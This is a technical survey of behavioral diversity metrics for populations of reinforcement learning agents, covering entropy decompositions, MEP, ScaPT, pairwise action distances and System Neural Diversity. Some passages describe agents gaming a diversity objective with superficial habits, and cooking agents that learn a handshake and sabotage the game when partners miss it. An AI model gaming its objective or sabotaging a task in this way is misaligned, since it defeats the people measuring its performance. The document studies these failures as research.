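# Metrics for behavioral diversity in populations of learning agents and their failure modes

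## What a population is and what a diversity metric does

A behavioral diversity metric is a number that describes how differently the members of a group of learning agents behave. Researchers use such metrics mostly in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents that learn by the same method can end up behaving alike, and a diversity metric can sometimes reveal this when their rewards do not. But the metric can also be high when the agents' differences are irrelevant to the task, and much of the literature is about how to avoid being misled by such differences.

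### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces the field with a foraging game. Three robots move about a grid and collect apples. Each robot and apple has a skill level, and robots can pick up an apple only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the apple's level.

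The *state* is a full description of this environment at one moment: where the robots and apples are, and which apples remain. An *observation* is the information one agent receives about the state, which may be complete or partial. An *action* is one of the agent's options at each step (here, four moves, "collect" and "do nothing"). The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. A *reward* is a number that follows the action, such as +1 when any robot collects an apple. An *episode* is one complete run, from the starting position until the apples or the time run out.

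An agent starts with a more or less random policy, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to bring in more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards from a starting state $s_0$:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. This sum is the *return*. Nothing in the formula refers to how the agent earns it, so policies that look quite unlike each other can have the same return.

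With several agents, the environment responds to their joint action. Three robots with six options each have 216 possible joint actions per step, and how well one robot's policy does depends on what the other two do. The *best response* to a policy is the policy that scores highest with or against it. Agents may all receive the same reward, as in the foraging game when every robot gets the +1. Their rewards may also be opposed, as in chess, or mixed, as among drivers who all want to avoid a crash and each want to get home quickly.

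### Teams, partner pools and archives

Researchers use the word "population" for at least three different things, and a diversity score has a different meaning for each.

A *team* is a set of agents that act in the same environment at the same time toward a shared reward. Its members may need to behave differently because their tasks differ. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) simulated two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, that had to cross a wall with one large gap and one small one. Neither robot could observe its own size. They never got through when both ran the same policy. When each learned its own policy, the small robot took the small gap and the large robot took the large one.

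A *partner pool* is a set of policies that a separate learner practices with. Its members need never interact with each other. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, explain that the pool should be varied because the learner acquires best responses to the teammates it trains with, and is likely to do worse with a new teammate if it never learned the response that teammate requires. The same reasoning applies to a pool of opponents in a competitive game.

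An *archive* is a collection of alternative solutions to one problem. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) describes MAP-Elites, the best-known method for building one. MAP-Elites divides a predefined space of behaviors into cells and keeps at most one solution in each. For a walking robot, the space might be its possible final coordinates. Variety in an archive is meant to aid search, since an agent learns only from the experience it collects, and a group that behaves in many ways collects a wider range of experience.

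These uses can nest. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a search in which each solution is a whole team, described by measures such as the number of dirty plates cleaned. It tests whether the variety was worth having by training one generalist agent with a pool of partners. Diversity within teams is then separate from diversity between teams. If ten kitchen teams each consist of the same cook and the same dishwasher, every team is diverse, but there is no diversity between teams.

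### The three choices inside a metric

Almost any behavioral diversity metric comes from three decisions: how to represent a behavior, how to compare two representations, and how to combine the comparisons into one score.

The representation might be the agent's action probabilities in a set of situations, the states it visits, a few measured features of an episode, or the returns it earns with various partners. A representation built on action probabilities also needs a list of situations. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define two agents as having different policies if even one observation leads to different action probabilities. Taken literally, an observation that neither agent ever encounters would be enough. Their distance between agents $i$ and $j$ therefore weights each situation $x$ by how likely it is:

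$$d_{ij} = \int D\big[\pi_i(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\; p(x)\, dx$$

Here $D$ is a rule for comparing two probability distributions and $p(x)$ is the weight. (Hu and colleagues use the same formula for differences in what agents can sense, what their actions do and what they get rewarded for, which are not differences in policy at all.)

Researchers disagree on where $p(x)$ should come from. Parker-Holder and colleagues sampled states at random and found that their results were not very sensitive to the choice. Bettini and colleagues object that random states may include some the agents never trained on, where a policy's output can be arbitrary, so they collect observations by running the agents. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares policies from separate runs of one algorithm, also uses the states that the trained policies reach. It argues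 that these states are part of the behavior, since two gaits lead a robot into different states. Using visited states seems right for measuring what agents do in practice, but scores for two sets of agents may then be based on different states.

A metric can also miss diversity when agents change their behavior over time. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two agents that perform different behaviors and swap them partway through the episode. If they swap exactly at the midpoint, their policies averaged over the episode are identical. A metric that assigns one average policy to each agent then gives a diversity of zero, even though the agents behaved differently at every moment.

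The metric also needs a rule for comparing agents. If one agent turns left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the rule might return the difference, 0.8, or a less direct measure. The common rules differ most when the agents are nearly certain of their actions.

The last choice is how to combine the distances, and averaging them can hide duplicates. If four agents form two pairs of identical agents, and agents from different pairs are a distance of 1 apart, then four of the six pairwise distances are 1 and two are 0. The average is about 0.67, while the smallest distance is 0. System Neural Diversity, which Bettini and colleagues propose, is this kind of average. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports both a population-wide figure and the figure for the most similar pair, for pools of eight partners in five kitchen layouts.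 Its own pool was about as diverse as that of an established method by the population-wide figure, but its most similar pair was slightly further apart than in the other pools in every layout. The population-wide figure alone would not have shown this small advantage.

### Why network weights are a poor guide

A policy is usually a neural network, but comparing networks' weights directly is a poor way to measure behavioral diversity, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the reasons. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, leaves every output the same. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in 100! ways. With the common ReLU unit, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero, doubling the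 incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones also changes nothing, and any other positive factor works equally well. Two agents can therefore have very different weights and act identically in every situation. Another survey, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), says that most early work on evolving networks encouraged variety in the weights, and that later methods rewarded varied behavior instead for this reason.

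Agents with identical weights can also behave differently. In another of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, two identical robots carried a bar with an off-center load through a gap. A single shared policy solved the task because each robot's observations showed which end of the load it had, so the policy could make the two robots do different jobs.

### The swap test

Action probabilities are a better basis than weights for measuring diversity, but they don't show whether a difference matters. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) proposes that a difference between two agents is probably irrelevant to the task if swapping their behavior leaves the reward unchanged.

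Their example comes from Overcooked, a cooking game in which players fetch onions, fill pots and deliver dishes. Two pairs of cooks divide the work in the same way and walk different routes through the kitchen. Exchange a cook from one pair with the matching cook from the other and the meals come out as before. Now add a cook trained to stay at the stove and rely on a partner for onions. The outcomes would look roughly like this:

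| Cook | With a partner that stays at the stove | With a partner that carries onions |
|---|---|---|
| Carries onions, clockwise route | Many meals | Few meals |
| Carries onions, counterclockwise route | Many meals | Few meals |
| Stays at the stove | Few meals | Many meals |

The two carriers may choose different actions at nearly every step, and their rows are identical. The stove cook's row is reversed.

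A full swap test has two parts. The tester first replaces one agent with another, keeping the partners fixed, and compares the returns. The tester then checks whether the best response has changed, meaning that an ideal partner would need to behave differently. Both parts are necessary because a swap can change the returns without changing the best response. For example, replacing a fast onion carrier with a slow one reduces the number of meals, but the ideal partner still waits at the stove. Rahman and colleagues use the second part when they call differences between teammates "superficial" if the same best response is optimal with all of them. In this report, a *functional difference* changes outcomes or best responses, and a *superficial variation* raises a metric but changes neither.

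An earlier version of the idea appears in *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007), a paper on how agents model one another. It examines how many kinds of teacher a simulated school bully needs to tell apart. Two kinds can count as one if they would act identically, or if they would act differently but mistaking one for the other would not lower the bully's expected utility. A looser version allows losses below a threshold. Swap tests on real agents need a similar tolerance because measured returns vary from episode to episode.

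Every swap test, including Pynadath and Marsella's, is made from the standpoint of one agent with one decision to make. Its result applies to the task, partners and disturbances that the tester tried. The carriers' routes are interchangeable in an open kitchen, but in a narrow corridor a clockwise and a counterclockwise cook would block each other. The result also depends on the partner. Sarkar and colleagues point out that an agent trained with a partner who always brings onions from the right may not react properly when a human brings them from the left. If the agent were more flexible and could take onions from either side, the difference would be superficial.

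In Rahman and colleagues' main example, whether a difference is functional also depends on the learner. A learner earns reward by reaching the same landmark as its teammate, and some teammates go to landmark A while others go to B. They count this as a difference that requires two best responses. But a learner that could watch its teammate and follow without losing reward would do equally well with both groups, so the difference would be superficial under their definition. The difference is functional for learners that have to commit early or that lose reward by waiting.

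Teams that perform equally well under normal conditions can perform differently when disturbed. In the off-center load task, a team with one shared policy and a team with two separate policies both reached the maximum reward. Bettini and colleagues then froze the policies and added random noise to the observations, at ten levels with 50 episodes each. The team with separate policies lost less of its reward. In a swap test without noise, the teams would have appeared equivalent. The teams differed in how they were trained as well as in how diverse they were, so the smaller loss may not be due to diversity itself.

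### Measuring diversity and rewarding it

Many researchers also add the metric to the training objective, so that agents maximize their return plus some multiple of their diversity score. Parker-Holder and colleagues vary this multiple during training. Once the metric is part of the objective, a high value no longer supports the same conclusion, even though the formula is the same. Among agents trained only on the task, a large distance between action probabilities may well reflect different roles, because training didn't reward the distance itself. When training does reward distance, it favors the easiest way to increase it, and walking around the other side of the counter is easier to learn than a new division of labor.

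Scores based on outcomes have this weakness too. Sarkar and colleagues describe what happens when training rewards agents for doing badly in cross-play, meaning with partners from a separate training run. In a cooking game, an agent can learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start as a handshake, and to sabotage the game if its partner does not pick it up. The score then suggests that the agents cook in incompatible ways, when they may cook the same way and differ only in the handshake.

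A third practice is to set diversity to a chosen level. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) does this in two separate steps. It measures a team's System Neural Diversity, then builds each policy from a shared part and an individual part and scales the individual parts until the team reaches the desired value. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a related control method, the constraint fixes only the amount of diversity, while the reward determines which behaviors differ. This is encouraging when the reward favors specialization. When the reward is the same for different behaviors, such as taking either of two routes across an open kitchen, nothing steers the required difference toward useful behavior, and the diversity score matches its target whether or not the difference is useful.

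## Action entropy and population entropy

The entropy of an agent's action probabilities is simple to compute, and many training methods already use it. It measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is. For a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, Shannon entropy is

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. One that flips a fair coin between two actions has 1 bit, and one that chooses among six actions with equal probability has about 2.58 bits (1.79 nats), the maximum for six actions. Entropy is higher when the distribution is more uniform and spread out (*Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, 2026). Averaging the entropy over states gives one figure for the whole policy.

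### Why training rewards entropy

Agents become more predictable as they learn which actions earn high rewards. If this happens too early, an agent stops trying alternatives before it has found the good ones. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning therefore rewards unpredictability by adding $\alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$ to the reward at each step, where $\alpha$ controls the size of the bonus. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, give exploration and stability as the reasons for adding this term.

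The problem arises in current language model training. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, studied GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. When the model already favored the high-scoring answers, each update concentrates the policy further, and entropy collapses. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems and tested them on six tasks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the trained model was less likely than the original to produce at least one correct answer, whether it had 16 tries or 32.

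Average action entropy doesn't measure differences between agents. Ten copies of one agent have the same average action entropy as the original. (Raising a language model's sampling temperature, which flattens its output probabilities, likewise makes each copy more random without making the copies differ.) The average is 0 for ten agents with different deterministic policies. Randomness within an agent is still easy to confuse with diversity across agents. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026) calls entropy a well-established measure of diversity in population-based search, then defines it as the expected entropy of a single policy, although its own method uses entropy estimated over trajectories.

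### Splitting population entropy in two

A better starting point is to average the agents' policies and take the entropy of the result. For $n$ agents in a given state, the averaged policy is $\bar\pi(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi_i(a)$. This is how an observer would predict the next action without knowing which agent was about to act. Its entropy is the *population entropy*:

$$H(\bar\pi) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\log\bar\pi(a) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\bar\pi(a)$$

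Now replace $\log\bar\pi(a)$ with $\log\pi_i(a) - \log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$, which is the same thing. The sum splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\pi_i)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}}_{\text{Jensen–Shannon divergence}}$$

The entropy of a population's average policy equals the average entropy of the agents' policies plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The average entropy measures how random the agents are individually. The divergence measures how far their policies are from the average policy, and it is 0 only if all the policies are the same. Ba and colleagues use this identity to distinguish variation within a model from variation between models. Answers sampled from a single model can vary a good deal, but the divergence is 0 because the same policy produced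 them all.

The divergence also has a meaning in terms of guessing. Suppose an observer sees one action from an agent picked at random. The mutual information between the agent's identity $Z$ and its action $A$ is the amount by which knowing the agent reduces uncertainty about the action:

$$I(A; Z \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid s, Z)$$

The first quantity on the right is the population entropy and the second is the average entropy, so their difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much an action reveals about which agent took it. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of agents. For two agents the limit is 1 bit, and *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) relies on this fixed 0-to-1 scale when it compares a human's policy with an AI system's.

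Take two agents that can each go left or right:

| Pair of agents | Average entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Population entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flip a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One always goes left, the other always right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One goes left 90% of the time, the other 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Population entropy detects the last pair, in which both agents have settled on the same action, but it cannot tell the other three apart. An observer who sees a single move can identify which agent made it if the two are opposite specialists, but not if both are coin-flippers.

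### Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song et al., 2021) introduced MEP, an influential method that rewards population entropy directly. MEP was designed to produce an agent that could play Overcooked with people it had never met. It first trains a varied pool of partners and then trains the final agent with that pool.

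They began with a quantity they call population diversity, the average entropy of the agents plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over all pairs. (KL divergence is the inner sum in the decomposition above, with another agent's policy in place of the average.) But the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, and the KL divergence between two agents has no upper limit. It is infinite if one of them takes an action that the other never takes. So they replaced population diversity with population entropy, which is never larger, has an upper limit, and needs only one pass over the agents.

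Training the pool then goes as follows. The algorithm picks one of five agents at random and has it play with a copy of itself. At each step, the agent receives

$$R(s,a) - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

which is the game reward plus a bonus for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. An action with an average probability of one half earns $0.69\alpha$, and one with an average probability of one sixth earns $1.79\alpha$. Finally, a new agent practices with the pool, meeting the partners it does worst with more often. The pool contains an early, a middle and the best version of each of the five agents.

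The bonus depends only on the averaged policy, so the agents can earn it without differing from each other. If all five choose evenly among the game's six actions, every action earns $1.79\alpha$, the highest average bonus possible, and the divergence is 0. The game reward discourages this, since agents acting at random deliver few soups, but only while the weight $\alpha$ is small.

Zhao and colleagues measured population entropy at eight weights. Four of them are enough to show the pattern (in nats, recorded at the point of best reward in training):

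| Kitchen layout | No bonus | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 | 1.194 | 1.127 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 | 1.353 | 1.364 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 | 1.122 | 0.996 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.079 | 1.460 | 1.703 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 | 1.791 | 1.791 |

They conclude that the bonus works, because entropy tends to rise with the weight. But the value of 1.791 in Counter Circuit is almost exactly the maximum for six actions, $\ln 6$. Five agents can have a divergence of at most $\ln 5$, or 1.609, so at least 0.18 nats must be individual randomness. All 1.791 could be, since five agents acting uniformly at random would produce the same figure. The paper's description of the trained agents also suggests some randomness, because with the bonus their routines were less predictable and one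 agent threw an onion into a random spot.

The main experiments used much smaller weights, 0.01 in four layouts and 0.04 in Forced Coordination. At 0.01 the entropy hardly changed, and in Coordination Ring it was slightly lower than with no bonus. Yet the final agent outscored five other methods in all five layouts when it played with a model of a human player, and the bonus contributed to that result. With real people, it did about as well on average as two humans playing together. It is hard to credit this to higher population entropy when the measured change was so small, although the measurements exclude the early and middle versions of agents in the pool. Some of the benefit may have come from better exploration, or from practice with less predictable partners.

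### Taking out individual randomness

The obvious repair is to reward only the divergence. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, do this in a method called ScaPT. It represents the whole population with one neural network that has a shared body and a small separate output module for each agent. The aim is to maximize the mutual information between the module and its action, given what the agent has observed so far. If agent $i$ takes action $a$ and all agents are equally likely, the contribution is

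$$\log \pi_i(a \mid h) - \log \bar\pi(a \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history of observations. The second part is MEP's bonus. The first part charges the agent for its own unpredictability. If all agents choose evenly among six actions, the two parts cancel and the agents earn nothing.

ScaPT does not train on this formula because its agents always take the action with the highest estimated value, so their action probabilities are 0 or 1 and provide no gradient. Hui and colleagues instead penalize the value that the other modules assign to the action one module took. They prove that lowering another module's preference for that action never reduces the contribution above if everything else stays fixed.

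The penalty also has a version for agents that output probabilities, but this version partly restores the earlier loophole because identical agents can lower their penalty by acting more randomly. Two identical agents that always take the same action incur a penalty of 1, while two that choose evenly among six actions incur a penalty of only 1/6. The mutual information is 0 in both cases.

The experiments used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Without the diversity term, the probability that two partner agents chose the same action quickly rose to 1. Training scores stayed high, so the convergence didn't show in the rewards, but the final agent did poorly with unfamiliar partners. Giving the diversity term a weight of 1 kept the partners different, while raising the weight to 10 made them worse at the game without making them more different.

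It is less clear whether removing individual randomness improves the final agent. In two-player Hanabi with a population of five partner agents, ScaPT averaged 20.8 points when paired with agents from other runs of the same method, compared with 20.1 for MEP in the same shared-network design. When paired with 40 agents from other methods, they scored 15.95 and 15.64, a difference well within the spread between runs. In the five-player game, ScaPT scored higher with a population of five (11.4 against 8.8 with agents from other methods), but MEP scored higher with a population of two.

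### Actions that identify an agent but change nothing

Mutual information measures whether an action identifies the agent, even if the action has no effect on the task. Consider two cooks waiting for soup, one standing still and the other pushing against a counter it already faces. A single action tells them apart, so the divergence is a full bit at every step of the wait, even though swapping the cooks would not change the meal. Training on this score encourages such habits because they raise the score without reducing reward. This is one way training can produce the superficially different teammates that Rahman and colleagues warn about.

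In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) distinguish skills by the states they lead to rather than by actions, because different actions can look the same to an observer. For example, if a robot arm grips a cup and the cup does not move, an observer cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing. They therefore minimize the mutual information between skill and action in a given state.

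Baram and colleagues show the same weakness in a single agent's action entropy. Suppose an agent has three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. Choosing evenly among the three gives the highest action entropy, 1.58 bits, but the next state then has an entropy of only 0.92 bits. Choosing each duplicate with probability 1/4 and the third action with probability 1/2 lowers the action entropy to 1.5 bits and raises the next-state entropy to 1 bit. Their remedy in deterministic environments amounts to treating duplicate actions as one. This would remove the waiting cooks' divergence but would not help with two routes across an open kitchen, which pass through different states and produce the same meals.

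The divergence is more useful as an upper limit on differences in success. Ba and colleagues compare slightly altered copies of a language model on questions with right and wrong answers, and prove that the copies' divergence in success never exceeds their divergence in answers. If two copies always give different wrong answers, they diverge by 1 bit in their answers and 0 in success. If one is always right and the other always wrong, both divergences are 1 bit. The difference is useful in that case, because taking one answer from each copy always yields a correct one, while drawing two answers from their averaged policy does so 75% of the time. Because of the upper limit, a low divergence in answers can rule out a large difference in success on that question. The guarantee is weaker for a long episode, where a single rare decision can determine the outcome but barely change the average divergence.

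### The specialization index

Some recent work turns entropy around and rewards predictability. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, has eight learners compete to make predictions under changing conditions, such as rising, falling, flat and volatile markets. Only the best learner in each round updates, and it becomes more attached to the condition in which it won. If $\alpha$ is now a learner's distribution of preferences over $R$ conditions, its specialization index is

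$$SI(\alpha) = 1 - \frac{H(\alpha)}{\log R}$$

A learner with no preference scores 0, and one that prefers only a single condition scores 1. Preferences of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 have an entropy of 0.668 nats, and the maximum is 1.386, so the index is 1 − 0.668/1.386 = 0.518. Across six real-world datasets, learners averaged 0.747 with an extra reward for competing in their preferred condition and 0.329 without it. Learners that chose methods at random averaged 0.127.

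But the index, like action entropy, is computed for one agent at a time. Every learner, and therefore the population, scores 1 whether all eight specialize in rising markets or two specialize in each of the four conditions, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their preferences is 0 in the first case and 2 bits in the second. Li concedes this in a proof about environments with only one condition, where every learner scores high but there is no population-level diversity. The "homogeneous" baseline in the experiments does not test a population of identical specialists, because its learners, which all use the same prediction method, score about 0.002 and so have almost no preference among conditions. On average, 87% of the available prediction methods were a regular choice of at least one learner, which is better evidence that the learners divided the work.

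Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, avoid the problem by comparing agents on results. Their agents reconstruct hidden parts of images from six domains, including faces, flowers and aerial photographs. For each image they find the agent with the lowest error, and they compute the mutual information between the best agent and the domain, scaled from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if one agent is best everywhere, but it can still be close to 1 when one agent handles nearly everything and the others have tiny niches, so they also report how evenly the agents share the role of best. Neither figure reflects how much better the best agent is, so two nearly equal agents, each slightly better in its own half of the domains, score as high as two real specialists.

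## Distances between agents' action distributions

The Jensen–Shannon divergence of a population compares each agent with the average of them all. Many researchers compare agents two at a time instead, because the results also show which agents are alike. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of observations, usually by running the agents.
2. Give each observation to both policies and record the action probabilities that each returns.
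3. Compute a distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Average the distances over the observations.

Two policies must be compared on the same observation. Two copies of one policy in opposite corners of a kitchen will usually act differently because they observe different things, and comparing each on its own observation would count that difference as diversity. The agents therefore need the same kinds of observations and actions. *Graph-SND* (2026), a sparser version of System Neural Diversity (SND), excludes teams whose agents differ in these, such as a drone and a wheeled robot, because comparing them would first require a mapping between their observations and actions.

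### Four ways to compare two distributions

Suppose one agent turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and another does the reverse. Call their action distributions $p$ and $q$.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

The total variation distance between two agents is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If their probabilities differ by 0.8 on each of two actions, the distance is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for agents that never choose the same action. For deterministic agents, its average over observations is the share of observations on which they disagree.

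*KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose one agent goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and a second agent does the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action distributions is 1.76 nats in either direction, but the order usually matters. For example, the divergence from an agent that chooses left and right equally often to the first agent is 0.51 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.37 nats.

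The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between $p$ and $q$ is the average of the KL divergences from each to their midpoint. It is symmetric, and for these two agents it is 0.53 bits.

The *2-Wasserstein distance* treats probability as material to be moved from one distribution to the other, and finds the cheapest way to move it:

$$W_2(p,q) = \left(\min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\gamma}\,\|a-b\|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

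Each $\gamma$ is a plan that pairs actions from $p$ with actions from $q$. $W_2$ depends on how far apart the actions are. If left and right are steering commands of −1 and +1, the optimal plan moves 0.8 of the probability a distance of 2, and $W_2 = \sqrt{0.8 \times 4} = 1.79$. If they are −0.1 and +0.1, $W_2$ is 0.18. Each of the other three measures has the same value in both cases.

Whether this sensitivity helps depends on the actions. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing hidden game-playing programs from their behavior, scores every wrong direction in a snake game as equally wrong, because no direction is almost right, but it uses a graded distance for the size of a poker raise. If all distinct actions are equally far apart, the basic Wasserstein distance, which averages the distance moved without squaring it, equals total variation.

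### Policies that become nearly deterministic

Robots often have continuous actions, and their policies often output a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu$ for the intended action and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the randomness around it. As training proceeds, $\sigma$ tends to shrink. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same $\sigma$,

$$KL = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

so the divergence goes to infinity as $\sigma$ approaches 0, however close the means are. For Gaussians with independent action dimensions, the Wasserstein distance is

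$$W_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \|\sigma_1-\sigma_2\|^2}$$

which tends to the gap between the means. With means 1 apart:

| Standard deviation of both policies | KL (nats) | Total variation | 2-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 1 |

A tester using KL would conclude that these agents became 10,000 times more different, even though their intended actions stayed the same. Total variation can't exceed 1, but it saturates. At $\sigma = 0.01$, two agents whose means are only 0.1 apart also score 1.00.

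Bettini and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason, and because it obeys the triangle inequality. If two agents are each within 0.1 of a third, they can be at most 0.2 from each other, whereas with KL divergence they could be further apart.

The Wasserstein distance also has drawbacks. It has no upper limit, and it depends on units, so recording speeds in centimeters instead of meters multiplies it by 100. It also counts differences in randomness, so two agents with the same mean action and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 are 0.4 apart. Hu and colleagues extend the method to policies that output other kinds of distributions by training an encoder that turns each output into a standard form. The distance is then measured in a learned space, so its size is harder to interpret.

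### Expected action variation

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a metric on total variation. To compute expected action variation (EAV), they run episodes with every population they want to compare and draw random states from each episode into one pool $S$. They then sample a number of actions from each agent in each state, and use the observed frequencies $\hat\pi$ as estimates of its action probabilities. For a population of $n$ agents,

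$$EAV = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\big|\hat\pi_i(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_j(a\mid s)\big|$$

(Their pseudocode omits the ½, but the range they state, from 0 to 1, requires it.)

They describe EAV as the probability that two randomly chosen agents will select different actions in the same state. This is only right for deterministic agents. Two agents that each choose by flipping a fair coin select different actions half the time, but the total variation between their action distributions is 0. Their expected EAV score depends on the number of sampled actions, and is 0.5 with one sample per agent, 0.18 with 10 and 0.06 with 100. Scores are therefore only comparable if they use the same number of samples, and a small number makes random agents look diverse. Bettini and colleagues avoid this problem by computing distances directly from the means and standard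 deviations that the policies output.

McKee and colleagues measured EAV in four games, with five training runs for each population size:

| Game | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch (gathering apples that regrow) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Overcooked | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Capture the Flag | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

EAV is an average over pairs, so adding agents doesn't raise it automatically. The typical pair really was further apart in larger populations. (Whether larger populations also produced better players varied by game.)

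Another experiment in the same paper helps interpret EAV scores. Four HarvestPatch agents were given an extra motive to reach a target split of rewards between themselves and the others. EAV was 0.37 when the four targets differed and 0.30 when they were identical, the same as with no extra motive. The metric detected the difference in motives, but that difference accounted for only 0.07 of the 0.37.

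### The distance inside System Neural Diversity

SND is an average of pairwise Wasserstein distances. For agents $i$ and $j$ in a team of $n$, Bettini and colleagues define the distance as

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|B|\,n}\sum_{o^t\in B}\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_2\big(\pi_i(o_k^t),\,\pi_j(o_k^t)\big)$$

where $B$ is the set of recorded time steps and $o_k^t$ is what agent $k$ observed at time $t$. Both policies receive every teammate's observations as well as their own. Agents 1 and 2, for example, are also compared on what agent 4 saw.

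They tested this with four agents that had to reach assigned goals on a plane. Every agent could observe where all the goals were, and its action was a velocity. The number of distinct goals varied from four to one, and each setup had five training runs:

| Distinct goals | Distance between agents with the same goal | Distance between agents with different goals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 1.38–1.49 |
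| 3 | 0.15 | 1.33–1.44 |
| 2 | 0.11–0.12 | 1.46–1.48 |
| 1 | 0.07–0.08 | – |

For scale, two velocities of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. All four setups reached the same reward, so the reward curves didn't show which agents had converged, but the distances identified them exactly.

This test is easy, though, because the agents differed in the one respect that mattered, their goals. Swapping the policies of two agents with different goals would send both to the wrong place. The experiment shows that the distance detects functional differences, but not that superficial differences score low, because agents heading straight for a goal can differ only slightly in superficial ways.

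### Which observations to use

An action distance can change a great deal depending on the observations used to compute it, even when the policies stay the same. Bettini and colleagues object to using random states, but their objection applies mainly to samples from all conceivable states. Parker-Holder and colleagues, whom they criticize on this point, sampled randomly from the agents' recent experience. Hu and colleagues likewise use trajectories from training, partly to exclude marginal situations.

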